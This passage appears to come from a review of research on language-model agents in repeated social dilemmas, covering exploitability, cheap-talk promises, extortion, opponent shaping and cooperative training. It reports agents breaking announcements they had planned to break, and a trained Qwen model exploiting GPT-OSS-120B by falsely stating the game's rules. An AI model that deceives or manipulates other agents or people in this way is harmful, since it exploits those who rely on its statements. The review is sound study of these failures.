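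The researchers define exploitability as the points an exploiter gains over what the same country earns when copies of the tested model play all seven countries. With two exploiters, the score is the smaller of their two gains, so it is positive only if both profit. They try several choices of country and report the highest score. The score measures the exploiter's gain but not its victims' losses. Each score also compares five ordinary games with only one exploited game.

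Even a single exploiter could profit. The agents disarmed while their neighbors were behaving aggressively, left territory undefended, and rarely organized a joint response. They kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks had begun. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old, but the agents could see the invasions on the board, so the failure is still worth remembering as one that doesn't depend on deception.

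### Plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how newer models treat other agents' stated intentions. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games, and each round had three stages. First, each agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take and what it would tell the others. The agents then publicly announced their actions, one after another. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its real action. The announcements were cheap talk, meaning they were not binding.

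After each round the agents learned what everyone had done and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which appeared in their next planning prompt. The researchers prompted each agent to maximize its own outcome. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers repeated each combination of game and group 20 times.

In groups of copies of the same model, the rate of broken announcements varied by game from 0% to 62% for Claude, from 15% to 97% for GPT, and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the mismatch between announcement and action more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but note that the written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. The final prompt also reminded each agent of its plan, which probably made the agent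 more likely to follow it.

The clearest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 of enjoyment, and a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5. If everyone orders cheap, each diner comes out $3 ahead, and if everyone orders expensive, $2 ahead. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains $5 of enjoyment but pays only $1.20 more, because the other four diners also pay $1.20 more each.

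When all five agents in a group were copies of the same model, Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 per round, almost the maximum for full cooperation, while GPT and Claude agents earned 2.00. Llama and GPT agents broke their announcements about equally often in these groups, but in opposite ways. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive option and then ordered the cheap one. GPT agents always ordered the expensive option, even when they had announced the cheap one.

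The next table gives the average payoffs when one agent of a different model joined a group of four and announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

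Given the rules, these averages imply that the GPT and Claude majorities ordered the expensive option practically every time, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Each time the Llama agent ordered the cheap option, it ended the round $1.80 behind, when it could have been $2 ahead.

Llama could have secured 2.00 per round by always ordering expensive, whatever the others did. It earned 1.18 less than that with GPT and 1.98 less with Claude. Llama's cooperation raised the GPT and Claude majorities' payoffs slightly above mutual defection, but they would have earned 3.00 from mutual cooperation. The lone GPT and Claude agents among Llamas fit the definition of exploitation much better. Claude earned almost twice the mutual cooperation payoff, while each of the four Llamas earned about a third less than that payoff.

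### Why Llama lost

Shi and colleagues propose that Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and adjusts its own order to match, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. A GPT agent that announces a cheap order but places an expensive one would then profit from a Llama agent that believes the announcement. The payoff gaps appear in the first round and last through all ten, which suggests that the agents start with this difference rather than learn it during the game.

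Parts of the data don't fit this account well. In the groups where one Llama agent announced first, the four GPT agents were deceptive in 79% of cases and the four Claude agents in only 14%. Since the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive option, they must usually have announced that they would. Yet Llama ordered the cheap option more often with them than with GPT, and lost more. Too much trust in promises can't explain why Llama did worse with the more honest group.

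The all-Llama groups are further evidence of this, since their agents heard each other announce expensive orders in almost every round and still placed cheap ones. Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent's order matched what the other side had announced. Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's matched Llama's 80% of the time, the reverse of what the theory would suggest. But this measure only records agreement, so an agent that always orders expensive will match every announcement of an expensive order, whether or not it pays attention to them.

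A simpler possibility is that Llama keeps cooperating too often with agents it can see defecting, much as the Diplomacy agents did. Both explanations could be partly true, since Llama may have believed GPT's promises and had other reasons for ordering cheap with Claude. Shi and colleagues suggest, as future work, telling the models explicitly whether announcements are binding, which would help separate the two explanations.

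The lone Llama agent earned less when it announced last, making 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. Shi and colleagues conclude that extra information hurts an agent that is too trusting. But every agent sees all the announcements before it orders, so announcing last changes only what an agent knows when it makes its own announcement.

The pattern reversed in one setting, where two Llama agents joined three GPT agents. The Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53. These averages imply that the GPT agents ordered cheap about nine times in ten, though they almost never did so with a single Llama that announced first. Neither explanation accounts for this result, which is a reason not to assume that Llama will be exploited in every mixed group.

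### Where the gap shrinks

An agent that cooperates in the Diner's Dilemma does unusually badly when the others don't cooperate. The table shows how far a lone Llama agent that announced first finished ahead of or behind the average of the other four agents in each of the six games.

| Game | With four GPT agents | With four Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | −1.55 | −2.60 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | −0.53 | −0.62 |
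| Public goods | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | −0.11 | −0.67 |
| Weakest Link | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| El Farol Bar | +1.71 | +1.22 |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. An agent that does less than the others also lowers its own reward, so it has little to gain from taking advantage of them. In the public-goods game, the gap is small because Llama itself contributed little. The gap there equals the difference in what the agents put into the pot, so out of five tokens per round, Llama contributed only about a quarter of a token more than the GPT agents. The GPT agents earned an average of 5.10 tokens, barely above the 5 that each player gets if nobody contributes.

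In the El Farol game, an agent that goes to a bar scores 10 points if fewer than half the group goes and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home scores 0. The game produced some of the largest payoff gaps in the study, although Shi and colleagues describe its gaps as minimal. A lone Claude agent finished more than 7 points per round ahead of four Llamas. The Llamas almost always stayed home, so the bar was usually uncrowded when Claude went. Two of the five agents could have gone and each scored 10, so the Llamas were missing an opportunity, but Claude's visits did not lower the scores of those that stayed home.

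## People playing repeated games against models

Most of the opponents so far have been scripts or other models. People may treat a model differently from another person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this before ChatGPT existed. In nine experiments, participants played each game only once, for small sums of money, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent copied choices that people had made in the same game.

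### The machine penalty

In one of these games, the first player either takes 30 points for each side or trusts the second player, who can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Second players expected people and the AI to trust them about equally often. When trusted, they chose 70 points each 75% of the time with a person and 34% of the time with the AI.

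The table shows this result next to three games in which both players moved at the same time. Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 50 points instead of the 100 for mutual cooperation, so players have no incentive to exploit a cooperator.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
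|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Karpus and colleagues found no significant differences between what people expected of the AI and what they expected of other humans, which did not support the idea that distrust might make people cooperate less with machines. People cooperated significantly less with the AI only in games where they could gain by defecting on a cooperator. The small difference in cooperation in the stag hunt also suggests that they were not simply trying to outscore a machine.

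The gap in the prisoner's dilemma is less certain than the one in the trust game. Each group had only about 100 people, and the test was one-sided. In a two-sided test, the gap would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect shrank in chicken.

In the last experiment, the partner took a risk for the participant with nothing extra to gain, and the participant then chose between an equal split and taking everything. With a human partner, 43% of participants chose the equal split, compared with 22% with an AI partner. Those who took everything reported feeling significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

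Researchers call this lower cooperation with machines the machine penalty. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding, but also concludes that AI partners do not consistently lower or raise cooperation.

### Later evidence for and against

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller drop in cooperation when ChatGPT decided for the other player. The 2,905 participants made choices in five games without seeing any results in between. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who kept the earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT made the other player's decision and 56% of the time when the other player made it.

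Distrust seems to have played a larger part here than in the earlier experiments. First players in a trust game trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted people (62% against 74%), and participants cooperated with it less in a stag hunt (70% against 76%). When they didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people.

ChatGPT always cooperated in this single-round prisoner's dilemma, which had payoffs of T = 8, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. If 51% of opponents defect, opponents as a group average about 6.5, more than the 5 they would get from mutual cooperation. The person ChatGPT plays for gets about 3.0, and would have got 5.4 if it had defected. Exploitation succeeded because the model had no later round in which to retaliate.

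The penalty may depend on who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* reports an experiment with 1,198 people, who reciprocated more with a machine if they knew a person would get its money. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty even though a real participant bore the loss. The penalty also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found it among participants in the United States but not in Japan.

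The model's behavior also affects whether people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Players had a new partner each round and briefly exchanged messages before each choice. Some students played other students and some played GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair version weighed both players' interests but slightly favored its own.

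Students who knew they were playing a machine cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents consistently kept their promises. The partners changed every round but were always the same type, so students could learn that a cooperative agent would never defect.

Students still broke promises to the fair agents more often than to people. Overall cooperation was similar, probably because the fair agents reached agreements more often. Wang and colleagues also found the most cooperation with agents that occasionally broke promises, but they note that this correlation doesn't show that breaking promises helps.

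### Seven games against GPT-5.2

In a repeated game, a partner can retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 234 students at two British universities, using the payoffs from the earlier worked example (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0) and a continuation probability of 0.8. Each student played seven games. GPT-5.2 had no memory of previous games, and the students who faced it knew they were playing an AI chatbot. At the end, the experimenters picked one game at random and paid each student £0.08 per point earned in it.

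There were four versions of the experiment. In the table, cooperation "broke down" if either player defected at any point in a game.

| Partner and chat | Students | Student's cooperation | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the student defected first | Rounds played after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 48.9% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 84.1% | 26.8% | 81.5% | 15.8% |
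| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 84.7% | 31.7% | 95.0% | 16.1% |
| Another student, chat before every round | 54 | 76.3% | – | – | 28.5% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, while 50% to 65% of students did, depending on the game. Cooperation broke down in about 243 games, and the model defected first in only one.

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six strategies best fitted the students' moves. Without chat, they estimated that 40% of students always defected and another 40% played grim trigger. These labels are approximate because the method assumes that people sometimes depart from their strategy. The estimated rate of departure in this group was 16.5%, so a student classed as always defecting might still cooperate in about one round out of six.

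The same method classed GPT-5.2 as playing tit-for-tat 90% of the time and grim trigger 8% of the time. After a student defected, it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it continued to the end of the game. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with the unforgiving GPT-4 in the study by Akata and colleagues. But a tit-for-tat player also keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, and many of these students did. The low estimate for grim trigger suggests that GPT-5.2 would usually have returned to cooperation if the students had cooperated again first.

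### Whether the defectors profited

In a game of this kind, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat can expect 105 points, while one who cooperates can expect 150. The actual games were slightly shorter than expected. All the students played games of the same lengths, with 30 rounds in total, so one can calculate what each approach would have earned.

| Student's play | Partner's strategy | Student's points | Partner's points | Student's average pay for one game |
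|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 900 | 900 | £10.29 |
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 650 | 391 | £7.43 |
| Always defect | Unconditional cooperation | 1,110 | 0 | £12.69 |

A student who always defected would have given up 250 points, or £2.86 in average pay. The model would have scored 119 points less than the 510 it could have secured by always defecting too. Defecting from the start beats cooperating only if the game ends after one round, which has a one-in-five chance of happening. After two rounds, a defector would have 54 points and a cooperator 60.

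These earnings are calculated rather than recorded. Anwar and Georgalos report only that students earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee. The remaining £9.89 is close to the £10.29 that full cooperation would have paid, but it is an average across all four versions of the experiment and doesn't separate defectors from cooperators.

More direct evidence comes from Cologne, where students played ten rounds against GPT-4 in August 2023. GPT-4 moved first in each round, so the students knew its choice before making their own. With neutral instructions, 41% of the students defected in the first round. These students earned 102 points on average, while those who cooperated in the first round earned 169. First-round defectors also earned less than first-round cooperators when the instructions described the game as a competition (118 against 174) or as a defense against a joint enemy (160 against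 176).

The students in Cologne chose whether to defect, and those who defected in round one may have kept defecting, so the gap of 67 points can't be attributed to a single defection. It is still consistent with the calculation for GPT-5.2. In both experiments, many people tried to exploit a model that opened by cooperating, and the model's retaliation made this a losing strategy on average.

Some of the students playing GPT-5.2 may have learned this. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Part of the rise could be because the last three games had only ten rounds in total, which left less time for cooperation to collapse.

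### How one chat changed the games

In the second version, students could exchange messages with GPT-5.2 for three minutes before each game but not during it. They cooperated in 84% of rounds, compared with 49% without chat, and the difference was there from the first round. Chatting again before every round added less than one percentage point.

Anwar and Georgalos think the chat worked by letting the two sides agree to cooperate. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so further conversation could add little. This is plausible, but the chat also served as a warning. GPT-5.2 stated a rule for its future play in 98% of these conversations, most often tit-for-tat, and threatened to punish defection in 96%. Students stated a rule in only 21%. Some students may have cooperated because they had agreed to, and others because they now knew they would be punished for defecting.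 An experiment could test this by having the model propose cooperation without mentioning retaliation.

The paper also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The figure for threats mostly describes GPT-5.2. It comes from the version with chat before every round, in which the model made about 544 threats and the students about 14. It covers 108 cases in which either speaker made a threat just after being defected on. Even if all 14 student threats are among them, GPT-5.2 defected in only 43% to 57% of its own cases.

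Cooperating in the other cases did not necessarily contradict GPT-5.2's threat, which may have been about the next defection, but it does mean that the model often forgave a student once they had talked. In this game, a constant defector earns more than it would by cooperating if its partner forgives more than 9/16 of defections, or about 56%. If GPT-5.2 forgave all defections at the rate implied here, a constant defector would earn between 139 and 151 points a game, compared with 150 for cooperating and 105 for defecting constantly against tit-for-tat. The estimate is rough, because the model might retaliate more against someone who kept defecting after promising to stop. Nobody in the experiment seems to have tested this deliberately.

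### The comparison with human partners

Students who could chat before every round cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student. This difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people do not cooperate less with machines than with other people once they can communicate.

The experiment had no version in which students played each other without chat, so it can't show whether the 49% cooperation rate with GPT-5.2 reflects a penalty against machines. Frequent defection against a cooperative machine isn't enough to show one, because people also defect on each other. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and continuation probability, pairs of people who couldn't chat cooperated only 26% of the time. But those players received a wrong report of each other's move 10%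 of the time, which makes cooperation harder, so the two rates aren't comparable.

The comparison with chat also has weaknesses. The students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were at Lancaster and had two minutes to chat before each round, while those who chatted with each other were at Birmingham and had 40 seconds. Either difference could account for the 8-point gap. The students without chat were also at Birmingham, but a difference in university is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap.

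The estimated strategies suggest that people were more lenient with the model than with each other. With chat before every round, 40% of students playing GPT-5.2 appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% of those playing another student. None of the students playing the model appeared to use tit-for-tat, compared with 40% of those playing each other.

These estimates are weak because such strategies can be told apart only in rounds after a defection, which made up 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2. The model also rarely defected first, so a student who never defected had almost no occasion to retaliate, and could look like an unconditional cooperator even if they would have punished a defection immediately. The difference between 40% and 15% was also not statistically significant.

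The finding that 40% of students always defected in the version without chat is better supported, because always defecting differs from the other five strategies in the first move. Nearly half of the rounds in that version also came after a defection.

### One model under three labels

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, compared human and AI partners without chat, but the partners differed only in their labels. The 30 participants each played three games of 50 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and earned money in proportion to their scores. The researchers described one partner as a person, another as an AI following rules written by programmers, and the third as a language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the partner's moves in all three games, and an experimenter posed as the human player.

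| Declared partner | All participants' cooperation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.0% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| Rule-based AI | 47.5% | 42.4% | 52.7% |
| Language model | 47.7% | 51.1% | 44.3% |

The first and last figures for women are calculated from the other columns. (Jiang and colleagues give 42.4% for women playing the declared language model, but both that figure and its standard deviation are identical to those for men playing the rule-based AI, so it is probably a copying error.)

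Overall, participants cooperated about 6 percentage points less with partners labeled as either kind of machine than with partners labeled as human, or roughly three rounds in 50. This machine penalty is small, and most of it comes from the men's results. Women cooperated most with the rule-based AI. The difference between men's and women's responses to the labels was highly significant, but it comes from only 15 people of each sex, all aged 18 to 29, so it may not hold for people in general.

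Every label was attached to the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the partners didn't differ in ability or instructions. But the model could respond to what each participant did. If the label made someone defect one extra time in the early rounds and the model retaliated, the two could have cooperated in many fewer rounds. The 6-point gap therefore combines people's attitudes to the label with the model's reactions to their play.

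## Opponents built or trained to exploit, and training that resists them

Always defecting against GPT-5.2 would have cost students money, because the model retaliated. An opponent can do better by cooperating just enough to keep its partner cooperating, and it can calculate how much that is or learn it through training.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, worked out such a strategy mathematically. They proved that in an endless game, a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. These are called zero-determinant strategies, because the proof works by making a determinant equal zero. An extortionate one enforces

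extortioner's average − P = χ × (partner's average − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. For every point that the partner earns above mutual defection, the extortioner earns χ points.

Under the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy that enforces χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. If the partner always cooperates, every round is either mutual cooperation or exploitation of the partner. The extortioner leaves mutual cooperation with probability 2/13 and returns with probability 7/26, so in the long run 7 rounds in 11 are mutual cooperation and 4 are exploitation. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73 points, and the partner averages 1.91. The table shows how this strategy does against other partners.

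| Partner | Extortioner's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round, even though this helps the extortioner three times as much. A longer memory doesn't help the partner. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory scores the same as some strategy that also remembers one round. The same relation therefore holds for a language model with the whole history in its prompt.

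The partner can refuse to cooperate in the hope that the extortioner will offer a fairer split. This lowers the partner's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing cannot bring a fairer split if the extortioner is a program whose strategy never changes.

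The measure of loss used so far does not capture the harm from extortion. The unconditional cooperator earns 0.91 points more than it could have secured by always defecting, so its measured loss is negative, even though its opponent earns 0.73 points more than it would under mutual cooperation. The harm appears only when the cooperator's score is compared with the 3 points it would have earned under mutual cooperation.

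*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortionate programs played against people and outscored generous ones when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. This fits the theory, since there is little point in holding out against a program that won't change.

*SODE* tested five small open models against fixed extortioners in 30-round games, with 50 games per opponent. The probabilities it lists for its "strong" extortioner correspond to χ = 3, as in the worked case, and those for its "mild" one to χ = 1.5. In a long game, a model that always cooperated would earn 1.91 points a round against the strong extortioner and 2.54 against the mild one. The reasoning models moved towards mutual defection, which kept the extortioner from gaining but mostly left them with only about 1 point a round.

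The two instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished between extortionate and generous partners. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 12 percentage points more with the extortioners, and Gemma 3 12B cooperated 7 points less. *SODE* describes this as passive compliance that leaves models open to exploitation. But these extortioners never changed their strategy, so cooperating with them was the most profitable reply until near the end of the game. This compliance would be a more serious weakness against an opponent that demanded more whenever the model complied.

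The reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points less with extortioners than with generous partners. The gap grew to 80 points when it was prompted to consider the long run. Its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed, even though cooperating would have raised its total score.

### A tournament of 240 strategies

Singh and colleagues tested models against a much wider range of opponents, using 240 established strategies from Axelrod's tournament and later research and repeating each pairing 20 times. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best of these strategies. The models opened by cooperating, retaliated against defections and sometimes forgave them. Their lead grew more slowly against adaptive strategies. Singh and colleagues take this as a hint that such strategies can exploit patterns in the models' play.

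Some of the results show how often a model outscored its opponent. This is a poor measure of cooperative play, because tit-for-tat, a cooperative strategy, never outscores its opponent in a match.

In a second experiment, the opponent switched strategies mid-game. When it went from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues describe the recovery as a return to a more balanced response. But if the opponent was still defecting, each time a model cooperated it scored one point less, and the opponent four points more, than if the model had defected.

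The study also compared the models with ten people, but it reports the results inconsistently. Its figures show the models adjusting to a switch in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, while its introduction says the models were slower. The discussion says people cooperated more after the switch, but the figures show them cooperating less (62.3% against 66.8%). Some scores also look impossible. A player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points with the stated payoffs, yet the models' listed average is 4.25. The paper also doesn't name the models, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a model adjusts when its partner turns against it.

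None of the 240 strategies was designed to exploit a language model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) instead built opponents from the models' own choices in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. The study used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's move and the other half to test it. The opponents earned between 15.9% (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56.2% (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than they would have if both sides had played perfectly. When the models had access to a randomizer, the gains fell to between −1.5% and 13.7%. Matching pennies involves no cooperation, but the result shows that recent models can be predictable enough for an opponent to gain by studying them.

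### Steering an opponent that is still learning

Opponent shaping goes further by trying to change what the other player learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) developed ShapeLLM, an opponent-shaping method for language models. Both players started as copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

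One player was an ordinary learner. After each episode of 20 rounds, a reinforcement learning algorithm made it more likely to repeat moves that had led to more points. The other player, the shaper, played five episodes before its own adjustment, so it faced five successive versions of the learner. Its prompt included the previous round's moves and a running count of outcomes, which let it track the learner's changes indirectly. Its training rewarded its total points over all 100 rounds, so a move that lost points in the first episode could still raise that total by making the learner more cooperative later.

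The table shows the average points per round after training. The baseline is a game between two ordinary learners.

| Game | Each ordinary learner | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The prisoner's dilemma scores imply that the opponent cooperated in about 99% of rounds or more, while the shaper defected in about 97%. The shaper earned 0.96 points a round more than mutual cooperation pays, and its opponent earned 0.90 less than the 1 point it could have secured. An extortioner could not do this well with these payoffs. Its average stays below 3.67 because its partner never has to accept less than mutual defection pays.

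During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The learner hardly ever defected by then, so it probably had few chances to discover that defecting would earn more. The results were similar when the learner initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper earned at least 3.95 in each case.

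Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. Both still ended up with 1.00, so extra information within an episode is not enough to gain an advantage. But the learner with the count lacked both the shaper's memory of earlier episodes and its longer-term training goal, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

The same method can promote cooperation. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the players learned to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86.

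These results have important limits. The model was very small, each move was a single token, and the players couldn't send messages. The opponent was also still learning. A shaper can't influence the parameters of a deployed model that its developer has stopped training, although it might influence one whose developer keeps training it on its past interactions. The scores come from games played after training ended, so they don't show whether the learner would have escaped exploitation with more training.

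It is also unclear whether larger models would resist exploitation better. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models at hide-and-seek against an opponent that models how another agent learns, and found that performance did not improve steadily with size. Qwen 2.5 scored lower with 72 billion parameters than with 3 billion, as both hider and seeker.

A model with fixed parameters can still adapt during a game, and this may be enough to make it exploitable. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this with small sequence models, which predict the next step in a series as language models do but were trained only on the game. They first trained an agent against random memory-one strategies, which taught it to identify its opponent and find a good reply within 100 rounds. Then they froze this agent's parameters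 and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt to its opponent.

When two such extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Weis and colleagues then trained agents partly against each other and partly against random strategies. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection.

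### How ordinary training makes agents greedy

Piche and colleagues found the same slide into defection when they trained language models. They used open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and three games of ten rounds each:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the moves labeled A and B.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. The agents state at the same time how much of each item they want. If they ask for more than there is, the program divides the item in proportion to their requests.
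- **Trust-and-Split**, the coin game with messages described earlier, which uses the same division rule. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other.

In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents do best if they reveal their hands honestly and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and averages 27.5 points.

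The models played against copies of themselves, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained each player to increase its own score. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted to mutual defection. In Split No-Comm, they asked for as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

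Nobody told the models to exploit anyone. This kind of training treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so it ignores how a greedy move changes what the other player learns to do. A developer who trains an agent to maximize its own bargaining profit could create the same problem by accident.

The same training also produced agents that effectively exploited other companies' models. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating the rules. For example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get most of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one example the researchers examined, it reasoned about arithmetic rather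 than about whether the other agent might be lying.

This is partly a failure to check a false statement rather than excessive forgiveness, and higher reasoning effort might have prevented it. But the attack was cheap. A similar one against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which the researchers ran only once, took about 56 hours on one GPU and cost $300 in model usage fees.

### The Advantage Alignment update

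To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It changes how much credit a move gets during training. A move with positive credit becomes more likely, and one with negative credit becomes less likely. The credit for an agent's move in round t is

A(t) + βγ × B(t) × [γA(t − 1) + γ²A(t − 2) + …].

A(t) is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it did from round t onward than in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this term. B(t) is the same quantity for the other agent, so it is positive when the round turned out well for that agent. The sum in brackets is the agent's record, which is positive if earlier rounds have gone well for it. The discount factor γ is below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight. β sets the strength of the added term, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

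The signs of the last two factors produce reciprocity. They give extra credit to moves that help the other side when the agent has been doing well, and to moves that hurt the other side when the agent has been doing badly.

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and defecting would raise the agent's own result by 1 and lower the other agent's by 3. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was −2 because the other agent exploited it, the record is −1.8. The addition is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8), or about +2.4, so the defection gets a credit of 3.4. If the previous advantage was +2 instead, the addition is −2.4 and the same defection gets −1.4. Training therefore encourages defection after a bad round and discourages it after a good one.

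If β is too small, the agents become greedy, as in ordinary training. If it is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly itself while hurting the other side, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Piche and colleagues made two other changes. They compared each game with others that had the same random deals, so that a lucky hand wouldn't look like a good move. They also had each agent play older versions of itself about half the time. Removing the deal comparison lowered agents' average score in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 points to 27.0, and removing the older versions lowered it in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run of all three games.

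### How the trained agents performed

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated after training with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected, much like tit-for-tat. The next table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the first agent's score before the second's. "Aligned" means trained with Advantage Alignment.

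| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Aligned and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

A greedy agent earned far less against an aligned agent than aligned agents earned with each other. Against a greedy agent, the aligned agent scored only 0.5 points below what greedy agents scored against each other in Split No-Comm, and 1.3 below in Trust-and-Split. An unconditionally cooperative agent scored 14.2 and 10 points below that baseline. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in these more complicated games.

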